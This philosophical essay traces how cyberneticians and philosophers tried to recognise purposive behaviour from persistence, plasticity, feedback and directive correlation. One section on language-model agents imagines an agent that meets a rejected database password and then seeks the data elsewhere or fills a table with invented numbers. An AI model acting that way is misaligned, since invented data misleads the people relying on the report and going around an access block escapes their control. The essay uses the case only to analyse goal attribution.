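# Persistence and plasticity as criteria of purposive behaviour, and their application to AI agents

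## The idea that purpose shows in a fixed end reached by varied means

Purposive, or goal-directed, behaviour is directed toward an end, as when a swallow flies south to reach a warmer climate. Philosophers call the study of ends teleology. Biologists often ascribe ends to organisms, but an end cannot be seen as a movement can. In the 1940s and 1950s, several cyberneticians (students of control and communication in machines and animals) and philosophers of biology therefore looked for criteria by which an observer could recognise purpose from what a system does. Most of their proposals start from the observation that a purposive system still reaches its end when disturbed, by another route if necessary. This observation led to two criteria, persistence and plasticity.

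Before cybernetics existed, William James used this observation in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) to mark off the subject matter of psychology. Iron filings fly straight to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever and never pass around its edge. Romeo also goes straight to Juliet when nothing is in his way, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way round. With the lover, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely". In his second example, air bubbles rising through a pail of water lodge under an inverted jar, although a slight detour would free them. A live frog in the same place swims up, meets the glass, searches about, and goes back down and out under the rim.

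James took the pursuit of future ends and the choice of means to them as the criterion of mentality, because in an intelligent agent the idea of an end that does not yet exist helps to determine what the agent does. But he cautioned that a useful result does not prove intelligence, since plant growth and digestion are useful to the organism and blind machinery could produce both. Physiologists of his day also required that the result stay the same when the machinery changed. Their stock example was a headless frog, which wipes acid off its right knee with its right foot and, if that foot is amputated, will often use the left one. Pflüger and Lewes argued that a mere mechanism could not do this, since pulling the trigger for one barrel of a shotgun does not fire the other barrel when the first is empty.

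James reported this argument without deciding whether it was sound. It has a gap, because a spinal cord could contain a second reflex that moves the left leg whenever the irritation outlasts the first response. The frog would then make the same sequence of movements without any idea of an end. So a change of means is better evidence of purpose than a useful result, but it doesn't show what inside the animal causes the change.

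### Russell's marks of goal-directed activity

The Scottish marine biologist E. S. Russell gave the fullest early list of outward signs. *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (Russell, 2018), an abridged reprint of a chapter from his 1945 book *The Directiveness of Organic Activities*, lists five signs, which he thought were normally but not always present. He applied them to growth and physiology as well as to behaviour.

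1. Action stops at the goal. A beetle on its back struggles until it has righted itself. It also stops struggling if an observer gives it something to cling to.
2. Action usually continues if the animal has not reached the goal. A salmon at a waterfall leaps again and again until it gets over or falls back exhausted.
3. Action may vary. If one method fails, the animal may try others. When an experimenter directs a stream of coloured particles at *Stentor*, a single-celled animal that lives in a tube, it bends away. If that brings no relief it briefly reverses the current of water that it draws toward itself, then contracts into its tube, and in the end breaks loose and swims off to make a new tube elsewhere. Where several methods normally work together, one may also make up for the weakness of another. A rat that has lost its pituitary gland, and with it part of its internal control of body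 temperature, builds much more nest.
4. Different ways and different beginnings may lead to the same goal. A newt that has lost the lens of its eye grows a new one from the upper edge of the iris, a tissue that has nothing to do with forming the lens in the embryo.
5. Conditions limit the activity but do not determine it. A flatworm that has shrunk through long starvation will, if cut in two, still form two complete and tiny worms, drawing on its own wasting tissue for the material.

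The beetle stops struggling once it gets a foothold, which suggests that its goal may be the foothold. An observer who watched only the struggle would say that the goal was to be right side up. What ends an activity is therefore evidence of its goal, and may correct a first guess.

Russell thought purposive behaviour required more than a stopping point. A stone rolling downhill also stops at the bottom, and, as he noted, an unstable physical system may reach the same equilibrium from different starting points. He distinguished purposive behaviour by its active persistence, its use of alternative means, and its success despite difficulties. Behind these he saw an element of striving, mostly unconscious, which he believed no inorganic system had. This claim was poorly received. *Directive Behaviour* (1945), the Spectator's review of the book, reported that the great majority of critical biologists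 had considered and rejected his views. According to the encyclopedia entry *Russell, Edward Stuart* (2024), he held that organisms obey physics and chemistry but that these cannot fully account for how organisms organise themselves and act. He was therefore not a vitalist in the sense of thinking that life breaks physical law. The writers who extended the idea to machines in effect kept his list and dropped the striving.

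### Persistence and plasticity

The goal, or goal state, of a behaviour is the end condition toward which an observer claims the behaviour is directed. This definition does not assume that anything in the system represents the condition or that the system ever reaches it. Because the goal need not be reached, the definition avoids an old worry that goals would have to act backwards in time. Tugby's *Teleology* (2024) answers this worry with the example of a knife, which can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything. A future event that never occurs cannot cause anything now. A perturbation is a change in the system or its surroundings that would keep the system from the goal if nothing compensated for it. The card, the wall and the inverted jar are all perturbations.

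Persistence is the tendency to return to a course toward the goal after a perturbation. Plasticity is the tendency to reach the same goal by different routes or from different starting conditions. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, illustrate both with a homing torpedo, which steers by the sound of its target. The torpedo shows persistence if the noise of passing whales draws it off course and it turns back toward the ship once they have gone. It shows plasticity if it finds the ship whether it is launched from the south or from the west.

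A working torpedo has both persistence and plasticity, but two badly designed torpedoes show that these are different properties. Suppose the first takes a bearing on a stationary ship at launch, sets its rudder and takes no further bearings. It has plasticity, because in calm water it will hit the ship from any launch point, but it lacks persistence, because the first cross-current will make it miss. The second follows a seabed cable that leads to the ship, and steers back whenever a current pushes it a little to one side. This makes it persistent but not plastic, since it finds nothing if the crew launches it a mile from the cable. The distinction still depends on how large a disturbance can be before it amounts to a new starting point, and Lee and McShea themselves allow that persistence can in principle mean a tendency to move toward the goal from any point.

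Plasticity also has two parts that are easy to confuse. Lee and McShea define it by starting points. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, follows the philosopher Ernest Nagel and includes different pathways as well. The torpedo can be launched from the south or the west, so its starting point varies. Romeo at the wall has the same starting point as before but changes his route. The word can cover both parts as long as it is clear which one a given piece of evidence shows, because a system could do well at one and badly at the other.

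These definitions let us sort Russell's marks. Continued action when the goal has not been reached is an early version of persistence, though a looser one, since it includes the sparrows that rebuilt their nest in the same gutter each time someone swept it away. Russell offered them as an example of persistence that can be quite unintelligent. Reaching the same goal in different ways and from different beginnings matches the definition of plasticity almost word for word. Variation of action belongs to both. When *Stentor* stops bending away and contracts instead, it takes another route to the same relief, and it does so because bending away did not remove the disturbance. The rat's extra nest is closer to persistence as Okasha describes it, in which internal adjustments compensate for a disturbance and keep the system on course.

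Persistence and plasticity leave out Russell's other two marks. One of them, that conditions limit an activity without determining it, is more a summary of the rest than a separate sign. Losing the other, the stopping point, is more serious, because a criterion based only on recovery and variety needs some other way to identify the goal. Some recent work has restored the stopping point. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama require that genuine teleological behaviour compensate for perturbations or use alternative strategies, and also that it begin in relation to a goal and come to a meaningful end, which may be success or a coherent abandonment of the attempt.

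### Outward behaviour and inner states

James and Russell described nearly the same pattern, a fixed end reached by varied means, but James took it as a sign of mind and Russell as a sign of life. The torpedo shows the pattern without having a mind or being alive. James and Russell disagreed about whether purpose consists only of this pattern or also requires something inside the system to produce it.

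In *Teleology* (1976), the philosopher Andrew Woodfield divided theories of goal-directed behaviour into externalist theories, which make no reference to the internal states of the thing that behaves, and internalist theories, which do (reviewed in Quilici Gonzales, Teixeira and Oliveira, 1983). The simplest externalist theory equates purposive behaviour with plastic behaviour. Woodfield thought this insufficient and tried to repair it while keeping it externalist, by adding that the action on which the plastic behaviour converges must also do the organism good, as eating or storing food does. He then rejected the repaired theory because of an imaginary case in which a genetic defect makes a calf suck the tip of the cow's tail instead of her teats. Sucking the tail does the calf no good, yet it is plainly what the calf is trying to do.

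The calf is a counterexample to the condition about benefit. It is less clearly a counterexample to externalism, because an observer could find out what the calf is after in the usual way, by moving the tail and seeing whether the calf follows. Woodfield's other objections to plasticity concern goals that a system never reaches or that cannot be told apart from others, and these are stronger objections to the outward criteria.

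Woodfield's own theory is internalist. In its simplest form, it takes "Peter took an antibiotic in order to cure his flu" to mean that Peter took it because he wanted to cure his flu and believed it would help. Read strictly, this would deny purpose to plants, primitive animals and every machine, so Woodfield also allowed inner states analogous to desires and beliefs. Quilici Gonzales and colleagues accepted the analysis but objected that desire and belief may be as puzzling as the purposive behaviour they are meant to explain. Woodfield also classed as internalist the theory that purposive behaviour is controlled by negative feedback, in which the system uses its remaining distance from the goal to reduce that distance. This theory requires something inside the system, but it need not resemble a mind.

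Writers classify Nagel's account differently. Lee and McShea put him among those who explain goal-directedness by internal mechanism, because he required the parts of a system to respond to one another. Okasha presents him as seeking a purely behavioural definition. Both descriptions have some merit. Nagel's main objection to defining goal-directed processes by an inner program was that we reliably judge which processes are goal-directed without being able to observe the program, so our judgement must rest on something else. Okasha replies that this confuses how we can tell that a process is goal-directed with what makes it so. We may recognise goal-directed processes by watching them even if an inner program is what makes them goal-directed.

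This reply seems right, and it matters for everything built on persistence and plasticity. The two can be useful evidence of purposive behaviour even if they sometimes mislead, but a single clear counterexample is enough to refute a definition based on them.

### Language-model agents and workarounds

The question has come up again with language-model agents. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to produce text. A language-model agent is such a model running in a loop that lets it call tools, such as a search engine or a command line, read the results and act again. The software around the model, called its scaffold, supplies the task, the tools, the memory and the loop. Suppose someone asks an agent to compile sales figures from a database, and the database rejects the password. The agent may stop and report the problem, look for a copy of the figures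 elsewhere, or fill the table with invented numbers. The last two are workarounds, actions by which an agent completes a task, or appears to, after something blocks the expected route.

An agent that finds a workaround resembles Romeo at the wall, and in some ways it is easier to study than James's frog. The scaffold can log every command, and an experimenter can block the same route a hundred times and compare what follows. The model's internal states are much harder to interpret, so criteria that need only outward behaviour are attractive here, whatever the evidence about agents turns out to be. But the old difficulties remain. Somebody else wrote the task, and the scaffold may be what keeps the model going after a failure, in which case the persistence belongs to the loop and not to the model. The invented numbers also raise the beetle's problem. They would be a failure if the goal were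 a correct table and a success if it were a full one, and an observer cannot tell which was the goal from the fact that the agent found another route.

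## Purpose as behaviour corrected by its error

A homing torpedo returns to its course when something draws it off, though it has no mind. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow took machines of this kind as a model for purpose in general. Their paper grew out of war work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast from tracking data where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed but led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback.

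### The branches of the classification

Rosenblueth and colleagues treated the object under study as a closed box and left its contents to a different kind of study, which they called functional. They defined the object's input as any outside event that changes it, its output as any change it produces in its surroundings, and its behaviour as any change in its relation to those surroundings. This definition of behaviour covers nearly everything, so they narrowed it by a series of divisions.

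"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first divides behaviour into active and passive according to the source of its energy. In active behaviour, the object supplies the energy for what it does, perhaps from a store it filled earlier. In passive behaviour, the energy comes straight from outside, as with a thrown stone, or stays outside while the object uses it, as with a soaring bird. The bird is an awkward example because the paper treats purposeful behaviour as a kind of active behaviour, so a hawk soaring toward its nest would not count as behaving purposefully until it flapped its wings.

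In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow divided active behaviour into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. For a cat chasing a mouse, this would mean being in the same place as the mouse at the same time. They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, but defended the concept by pointing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass of water chooses the goal, and the muscles act without separate commands. They concluded that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact.

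Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow rejected the view that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to have no purpose. A clock serves its maker's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement is not directed toward any particular final condition. A gun can be used to hit a target, but it can also be fired at random, so hitting a target is not intrinsic to how it works. A target-seeking torpedo, by contrast, is purposeful in itself.

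Rosenblueth and colleagues divided purposeful behaviour according to whether it uses feedback. In engineering, feedback can mean any return of some of an apparatus's output as input, and it is positive if the returning signal adds to the original input. Rosenblueth and colleagues meant negative feedback, in which an object's margin of error relative to its goal controls its behaviour and restrains movements that would otherwise overshoot. A machine that follows a moving light uses negative feedback. They classed a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful behaviour without feedback, because the strike is probably over before a nerve impulse could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. They put a machine set to hit a luminous object, but unable to detect light, in the same class. They reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, so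 in their usage it did not imply that a future event causes a present one.

The last division concerns prediction. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it and does not anticipate where a moving source will go. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict either, because smell gives it information about space and none about time. A cat runs toward the place where the mouse is going to be, which is first-order prediction. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target must foresee the paths of both target and stone, which is second-order prediction, and shooting with a sling or a bow requires a higher order still. An anti-aircraft gunner must foresee the paths of the aircraft and the shell. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggests that part of the gap between humans and other mammals may lie in the order of prediction each nervous system can manage.

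They acknowledged that each division picks out one interesting feature and leaves an "amorphous remainder", and they did not claim that nature is divided this way. They adopted the scheme partly because it singled out predictive behaviour and because the same analysis applied to organisms and machines.

### A feedback loop in numbers

Suppose a torpedo is 10 metres to the right of its proper line and takes readings at regular intervals. At each reading it measures its error and, before the next, moves back by a fraction *k* of that error. If the error now is *e*, the next error is

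*e* − *ke* = (1 − *k*)*e*

so every step multiplies the error by 1 − *k*. A negative error means that the torpedo is to the left of the line.

| *k* | Error at successive readings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | Closes in from one side |
| 1.5 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25 | Overshoots each time but settles |
| 2 | 10, −10, 10, −10 | Swings for ever |
| 2.2 | 10, −12, 14.4, −17.3 | Swings wider each time |
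| −0.2 | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3 | Runs away on one side (positive feedback) |

The error shrinks only if *k* is between 0 and 2. At *k* = 2.2, the torpedo still starts each correction in the right direction, but it moves 22 metres to correct an error of 10. It takes no reading on the way, so it crosses the line and ends up 12 metres off on the other side. Its errors are then the same size as those of the positive loop in the bottom row.

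Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that chases a moving light but turns too far, receives a stronger stimulus from the other side, and turns back too far. Its swings widen until it misses the light. They attributed this to inadequate damping, which makes the feedback positive at certain frequencies of oscillation. In *Organisms as Agents*, a dissertation on purpose in biology, Nahas (2025) recounts that Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any patients overshoot like this when they try to pick up a pencil. Rosenblueth replied that they do, and that the condition, called purpose tremor, often follows injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. Such a patient seems normal at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more as it nears his mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the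 feedback involved in purposeful movement. The resemblance between patient and machine does not establish this hypothesis, which physiologists would have to test.

The patient also poses a problem for their definitions. They wrote that his purpose will not be fulfilled, so they evidently credited him with one. But if the feedback in his arm has become positive, his movement no longer meets their definition of teleological behaviour. They could still call it purposeful, but only because someone may interpret it that way. The arm does not show persistence either, since each swing leaves it further from the mouth. The evidence that he is trying to drink comes from other facts, such as the request he has just agreed to.

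Even a well-damped loop may stop short of its goal. Suppose *k* is 0.5 again, but a current pushes the torpedo 1 metre to the right between readings. The error now runs 10, 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and settles at 2, where each correction of 1 metre exactly cancels the current. The torpedo's final condition is 2 metres off the line, though it is still steering towards the line. An observer who took the final condition to be the goal would be wrong.

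### Purposeful behaviour without feedback

Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", but a few lines later they gave examples of purposeful behaviour without it, such as a snake striking at a frog. They reasoned that some signal from the goal must direct the behaviour at some time. Nahas thinks they use "feedback" in two senses. In the strike, a signal from the goal only starts the behaviour, whereas in teleological behaviour signals go on modifying it. This fits the snake, which sees the frog before it strikes. In terms of the loop, the snake makes a single correction with *k* = 1 and takes no further reading. If the frog stays put, the error falls to zero, and if it jumps 8 centimetres to one side, the strike misses by 8 centimetres.

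Nahas's interpretation does not show that the machine that cannot detect light is purposeful. No signal from the lamp ever reaches the machine, and it was the person aiming it who observed where the lamp was. If that person's observation counts, a gun is purposeful too, because the shooter looks at the target. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" excludes the gun and should have excluded this machine for the same reason.

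"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also misclassifies the thrown stone. It makes prediction a subdivision of behaviour under feedback, but nobody can steer a stone after letting go of it. The thrower can use feedback until release, as the gunner can until firing. After that, neither can make corrections, so both have to rely on prediction.

Purposeful behaviour without feedback can therefore be plastic, but it cannot be persistent. A snake can strike at a frog on its left or its right, but it cannot compensate for anything that happens during the strike. A torpedo that takes one bearing at launch and then holds its rudder has the same limitation. However, whether behaviour involves feedback depends on how much of it one considers. If the snake missed and corrected its error in a second strike, the hunt as a whole would involve feedback, although neither strike did.

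### Behaviour or mechanism

Lee and McShea class the three authors' account among those that explain goal-directedness by mechanism, although the three deliberately ignored internal structure. Others have read it similarly. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI systems, credits the three with showing that goal-directedness is a structural property. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback control, describes their view as explaining purpose by present causes that act in a circle.

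Nahas defends the other reading, that "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) defines negative feedback by observable inputs and outputs alone. He quotes a 1945 paper in which Rosenblueth and Wiener observed that different physical structures can give the same output for the same input. The 1943 paper also ends by separating teleology, which concerns behaviour, from causality, which concerns functional relationships. Nahas calls its account mechanistic only in the restricted sense that certain machines stand in the same relation to their surroundings as organisms do to theirs, as a torpedo and a cat can even if their internal structures differ.

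Nahas is right about their stated method, but their definition requires more than a record of movements, because the claim that the error controls the behaviour is causal. In calm water with a stationary ship, a torpedo that takes one bearing and a torpedo that steers all the way could leave the same track. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to move the ship after launch and see whether the track changed. This test is still behavioural, since nobody has to open the torpedo. A positive result shows that information about the error reaches the steering, but not which parts carry it. So the account is about mechanism in a thin sense, because it requires a loop of some kind but does not specify what the loop is made of.

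"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" sometimes discusses internal structure as well as observable behaviour. It says that a machine that follows a light predictively needs a structure able to interpret what its sensors receive, and its suggestion about the cerebellum concerns a particular organ.

### Taylor's objection

The philosopher Richard Taylor objected to nearly all of their definitions. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, already treated the account as one about mechanism, as his title shows. His main complaints fit together into an argument that the definition of purposeful behaviour excludes far too little:

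1. Behaviour is any change in a thing's relation to its surroundings. Taylor noted that a perfectly static object therefore "behaves" whenever things around it move.
2. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation with another object or event. The authors used the word "correlation" only once and did not define it. Taylor took it in the ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation.
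3. Anything that comes to a stop stands in some mutual relation to something. The argument needs this step, and it is hard to deny.
4. The definition therefore allows an observer to call almost any outcome a goal. To single out one outcome of an inanimate process, Taylor thought, the observer will tacitly bring in human purposes.

Static objects pose little problem for *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, which counts only active behaviour as purposeful, because a static object supplies no energy. A clock is a harder case, since its spring does supply energy and it will stop one day. Rózsahegyi (1969), in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, an article on the cybernetic notion of an inner goal, imagines a wall clock that has stopped at eleven. Its hands have reached a definite final position, but this was plainly not the goal of their movement. *Behavior, Purpose and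 Teleology* excludes clocks because their movement does not strive toward a final condition, but its definition of a goal does not mention striving. The paper relies on the word to exclude clocks, as Russell relied on it to distinguish an animal from a rolling stone, and explains it no better than he did.

### The reply and the rejoinder

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied with some exasperation in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (October 1950), complaining that there was "little, if anything, in our paper to which he does not emphatically object".

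They held that human purposes are irrelevant to whether a machine is purposeful. In one example, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, a car follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver. The example is persuasive about the chase, since the car turns when the man turns in both cases, but less so about where the purpose comes from, because somebody presumably built the controls to catch him.

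Rózsahegyi's reconstruction of their position gives a better answer to the third step of Taylor's argument. A final condition counts as a goal only if it is part of how the thing itself works. A gun fires the same way whether or not anything is in front of it, but when a target appears, it changes a torpedo's whole course, and nobody can explain that course without mentioning the target. By this standard the stopped clock has no goal, because eleven o'clock had no effect on how its hands moved beforehand.

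But the reply also widened the class of purposeful things. Nahas notes that Rosenblueth and Wiener now accepted passive purposeful behaviour, such as the movement of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel. Dropping the energy requirement fitted the way cybernetics was developing. In *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* (1948), the cybernetician Warren McCulloch had already treated energy as irrelevant, since what goes round a feedback circuit is information. Without that requirement, however, little in the definition excludes a thing that comes to rest where physical forces take it. If a weighted wheel is purposeful, Russell's stone at the bottom of its hill probably is too, which is close to Taylor's complaint.

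Taylor's rejoinder welcomed the clarifications but denied that they settled the fundamental questions. Rosenblueth and Wiener had rebuked him for offering no account of purpose himself, so he now gave one in terms of belief and desire. He used both words broadly, so that a man whose chair collapses may be said to have believed it would hold him even if he never thought about it. Taylor also observed that the cyberneticians' thesis was not new. More than thirty years earlier, Ralph Barton Perry had discussed almost the same view in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor among his examples. Perry himself, however, provisionally defined purposive action as action determined by its agreement with the agent's expectation, and it is doubtful that a thermostat's set temperature is an expectation.

 

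Taylor also remarked in passing that people can know what they are trying to do without watching their own behaviour. The 1943 paper itself traced the concept of purpose to our awareness of voluntary activity. If so, a method that examines only inputs and outputs leaves out the evidence that first gave the concept its meaning. Torpedoes may still have purposes, but calling them purposeful extends the word beyond its original cases, and that extension needs its own justification.

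### What "may be interpreted" can mean

Much of the dispute depends on the phrase "may be interpreted". If it means only that somebody could describe the behaviour as aimed at something, Taylor is right and the stopped clock counts as purposeful. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow partly conceded this in 1943, when they called their definition relatively vague "and hence operationally largely meaningless" but kept the concept because it was useful. If the phrase means that an observer has good grounds for the interpretation, the definition should state those grounds, but it does not.

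The 1943 account's treatment of behaviour under negative feedback survives Taylor's criticism, because an observer can identify the goal of such behaviour. *The Things We Do*, the book that contains *The Engineering of Purpose*, gives the example of a car's cruise control. The driver presses a button at 65 miles an hour, and the system holds that speed. The goal came from a human being, as Taylor would expect, but a passenger who had not seen the button pressed could still discover it by noting the speed to which the car returns after hills and headwinds. The passenger's claim could also be false, unlike a claim that something "may be interpreted" in a certain way.

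The test still leaves some doubt about how to describe the goal. Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out in their reply that a light-sensitive machine may seek the light or avoid it. Rózsahegyi infers that the goal must be a relation between the machine and the light, which agrees with the 1943 definition. Yet several examples in the 1943 paper name an object as the goal, such as the light, the source of a sound or a rabbit. Israel Scheffler later based an objection on this shift from final condition to object.

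The snake is a harder case because there is no correction to observe once the strike has begun. An observer would have to compare many strikes to see whether they vary with the frog's position. If they did, that would be evidence of plasticity, which the 1943 definition did not require.

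## One end across many circumstances

The Cambridge philosopher R. B. Braithwaite based a definition of goal-directed behaviour on comparisons like the one between a snake's many strikes, first in a 1947 address, *Teleological Explanation*, and then in his book *Scientific Explanation* (1953). Gerd Sommerhoff, a school science teacher, gave a more demanding account in *Analytical biology* (1950), where he defined a relation he called directive correlation. Both men defined purpose by the range of circumstances in which the same end follows, and neither made feedback part of the definition.

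### Braithwaite's plasticity

If a maze has several entrances and food at its centre, a hungry rat with a good sense of smell will reach the food whichever entrance it starts from. Kodaj (2023) uses this example in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* to revive Braithwaite's idea, and it also illustrates the original.

What the rat does next depends on its present state and on whatever in its surroundings affects it. So if the rat starts in a state *s*, each set of surrounding conditions *f* leads to one chain of events. The entrance where someone puts the rat down is one of these conditions. Some chains end in the goal *G*, being at the food, and others do not. Braithwaite collected the conditions whose chains do:

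*V* = all conditions *f* such that the chain from *s* under *f* ends in *G*

He called this set the variancy. Behaviour is plastic with respect to *G* if *V* has more than one member. For the healthy rat in a maze with four entrances, *V* contains all four. Kodaj also imagines a rat that finds the food from one entrance and scratches its ear at the others. Its *V* has one member, so its behaviour is not plastic.

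This definition does not require the future to cause anything. Every chain runs forward from *s*, and the goal is used only to separate the chains that reach it from those that don't. It can be true that the rat is heading for the food when it sets off, even if the roof then collapses and the rat never gets there.

Braithwaite's set includes conditions that never arise, but these describe the rat without acting on it, much as "fragile" describes what a glass would do if someone dropped it. His account therefore does not replace a future cause with merely possible ones. Kodaj considers a defender of backward causation who does make that move, claiming that when an accident stops a process, its success in some other possible world caused it. He rejects the idea because merely possible events cannot act. Tugby (2024) develops the parallel with fragility and similar properties in *The property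 of goal-directedness*. He notes that critics took Braithwaite to be speaking only of successes already observed, and that the obvious repair is to include what the system would do in other circumstances.

Braithwaite disagreed with those who thought that goals explain nothing, such as the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who is quoted in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) as holding that asking about purposes had not led to scientific knowledge, whereas asking about mechanical causes had. Braithwaite thought that explanation by goals was valuable when knowledge of *V* comes from past observation. Someone who has seen the rat arrive from three entrances can reasonably predict that it will arrive from the fourth, without knowing which turnings it will take or how its nerves work. If someone had worked out *V* from causal laws, those laws would already predict each step, and mentioning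 the goal would add little. Kodaj makes a related point about the most extreme goals he considers, those that nothing more basic explains. The various starts and obstacles that a system with such a goal can cope with may have nothing in common except that the system still reaches *G*.

The weak part of the definition is "more than one". Woodfield objected that an observer can make almost any behaviour plastic by describing its beginnings finely enough. The rat that succeeds from only one entrance also reaches the food from a start that differs by a single molecule, so *V* has two members, and the observer can add as many more as he likes. Kodaj replies that the observer must describe the beginning and the end at the same level of detail. This seems right, since two runs that differ by a molecule at the start are unlikely to end in states that match molecule for molecule. But a rat that succeeds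 from only two neighbouring entrances out of a hundred would still count as plastic, even if it did the same thing in both cases.

### Sommerhoff's directive correlation

According to Okasha, Nagel approved of Sommerhoff's aim, which was a single account of goal-directedness for human agents, for organisms without intentions and for inanimate systems. Sommerhoff's relation has four terms:

- The coenetic variable, *C*, is a condition at an early time *t*₀. The name comes from the Greek for "common", because two later things depend on it.
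- The response, *R*, is what the system does at a later time *t*₁.
- The environmental condition, *E*, is the state of the relevant surroundings at *t*₁.
- The focal condition, *G*, is the outcome at a still later time *t*₂. It plays the part of the goal.

Since the response and the surroundings both depend on the coenetic variable, we can write *R* = *r*(*C*) and *E* = *e*(*C*). The response is directively correlated with the surroundings, with respect to *G*, if *C* has a set of at least two possible values for which the following hold:

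1. Different values of *C* give different responses and different surroundings.
2. For any values *c* and *c*′ in the set, the response *r*(*c*) in the surroundings *e*(*c*′) leads to *G* if *c* = *c*′, and fails to lead to *G* otherwise.

The second condition, which matters most, requires each response to succeed in its own circumstances and fail in the others. Sommerhoff also required *R* and *E* to be independent variables, to exclude cases such as a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Nagel adopted this requirement and called it orthogonality.

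Only one value of *C* occurs on any occasion, so the relation is counterfactual. It means that, had *C* been *c*′ instead of its actual value *c*, the response and the surroundings would both have been different and *G* would still have followed. One success therefore cannot establish the relation. The relation also explains why purposive behaviour can look like foresight. The response suits surroundings that it did not cause, and that may not yet have existed at *t*₀, because it shares a past cause with them.

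### A torpedo and three bearings

Suppose a torpedo takes one reading of a ship's bearing, holds its rudder at one angle for a fixed few seconds, and then runs straight. A rudder angle of 10 degrees turns it 20 degrees. The ship is at anchor in one of three places: 20 degrees left of the torpedo's initial heading, dead ahead, or 20 degrees right. The ship's bearing at the reading is *C*, the rudder angle is *R*, the ship's position during the torpedo's run is *E*, and a hit is *G*.

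| Rudder angle | Ship 20° left | Ship dead ahead | Ship 20° right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° left | Hit | Miss | Miss |
| 0° | Miss | Hit | Miss |
| 10° right | Miss | Miss | Hit |

A working torpedo sets its rudder by the bearing it reads, so its runs lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, and it hits all three ships. A torpedo with a fixed rudder stays in one row and hits one ship. Of the 27 ways to assign one of these rudder angles to each bearing, only one hits all three ships.

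This torpedo takes no readings after it sets its rudder, so it has no feedback from then on. It still satisfies Sommerhoff's relation, as would a snake whose strike depends on where it last saw the frog. The relation therefore covers purposeful behaviour without feedback, which Rosenblueth and his colleagues recognised but had trouble defining. They also describe a machine that is set to hit a lamp but cannot detect light. The relation holds for the machine and the person who aims it together, because moving the lamp before the person takes aim would change both the aim and the lamp's later position. If the lamp moves afterwards, the machine does not respond.

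Sommerhoff's relation also covers persistence if *C* is a disturbance. Suppose a cross-current begins at *t*₀ and the torpedo senses it. The current determines both how far the water will carry the torpedo sideways and how far the torpedo turns its rudder to compensate, and the two cancel. A torpedo that steers by feedback repeats this with each new reading, which supplies a new value of *C*. Feedback and a single well-aimed shot can thus both produce a directive correlation.

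The table also helps with Woodfield's molecule. If the rat makes the same movements from two starts that differ by a molecule, its response has not varied with *C*. Even if the movements differ imperceptibly, each set would work as well from the other start. No mismatched pair fails, so the movements and the starts are not directively correlated. The observer has to compare starts that differ enough for the wrong response to fail.

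### Degree and time scale

Braithwaite's definition classes behaviour as either plastic or not, though *V* can be large or small. Sommerhoff gave directive correlation a degree, which depends on the range of values of *C* over which the relation holds. Suppose one torpedo detects ships up to 30 degrees on either side of its line, another detects them up to 60 degrees, and each hits whatever it detects. The second has the higher degree of directive correlation, because it covers 120 degrees of bearing instead of 60. The degree measures how much variation the system can cope with, not how quickly or directly it reaches the ship.

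Comparisons are harder when more than one condition varies. Suppose the torpedo with the narrower hearing can handle a current of four knots, and the other can handle only one knot. Neither torpedo's range of conditions contains the other's, so neither ranks higher overall unless someone decides how many degrees of bearing count as much as a knot of current.

Sommerhoff also classified directive correlations by the time between the coenetic variable and the response. In ordinary behaviour this may be a fraction of a second, as when a cat turns to follow a mouse. In learning, the coenetic variable occurs earlier in the animal's life, and in evolutionary adaptation it occurs in the environment of the animal's ancestors. He saw a movement, a learned skill and an inherited trait as examples of the same relation.

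In a 1974 passage quoted in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, Sommerhoff described a rat that has learned the way to the food box in a maze. If someone floods the maze and drops the rat in at the entrance, it swims to the box. He concluded that a list of an animal's responses in different experiments is really a list of its goals, not its movements. The coenetic variable here is the place of the food during training, which determined both the route the rat learned and where the food is now. The flood rules out the idea that the rat learned only a sequence of leg movements, because swimming requires a different sequence.

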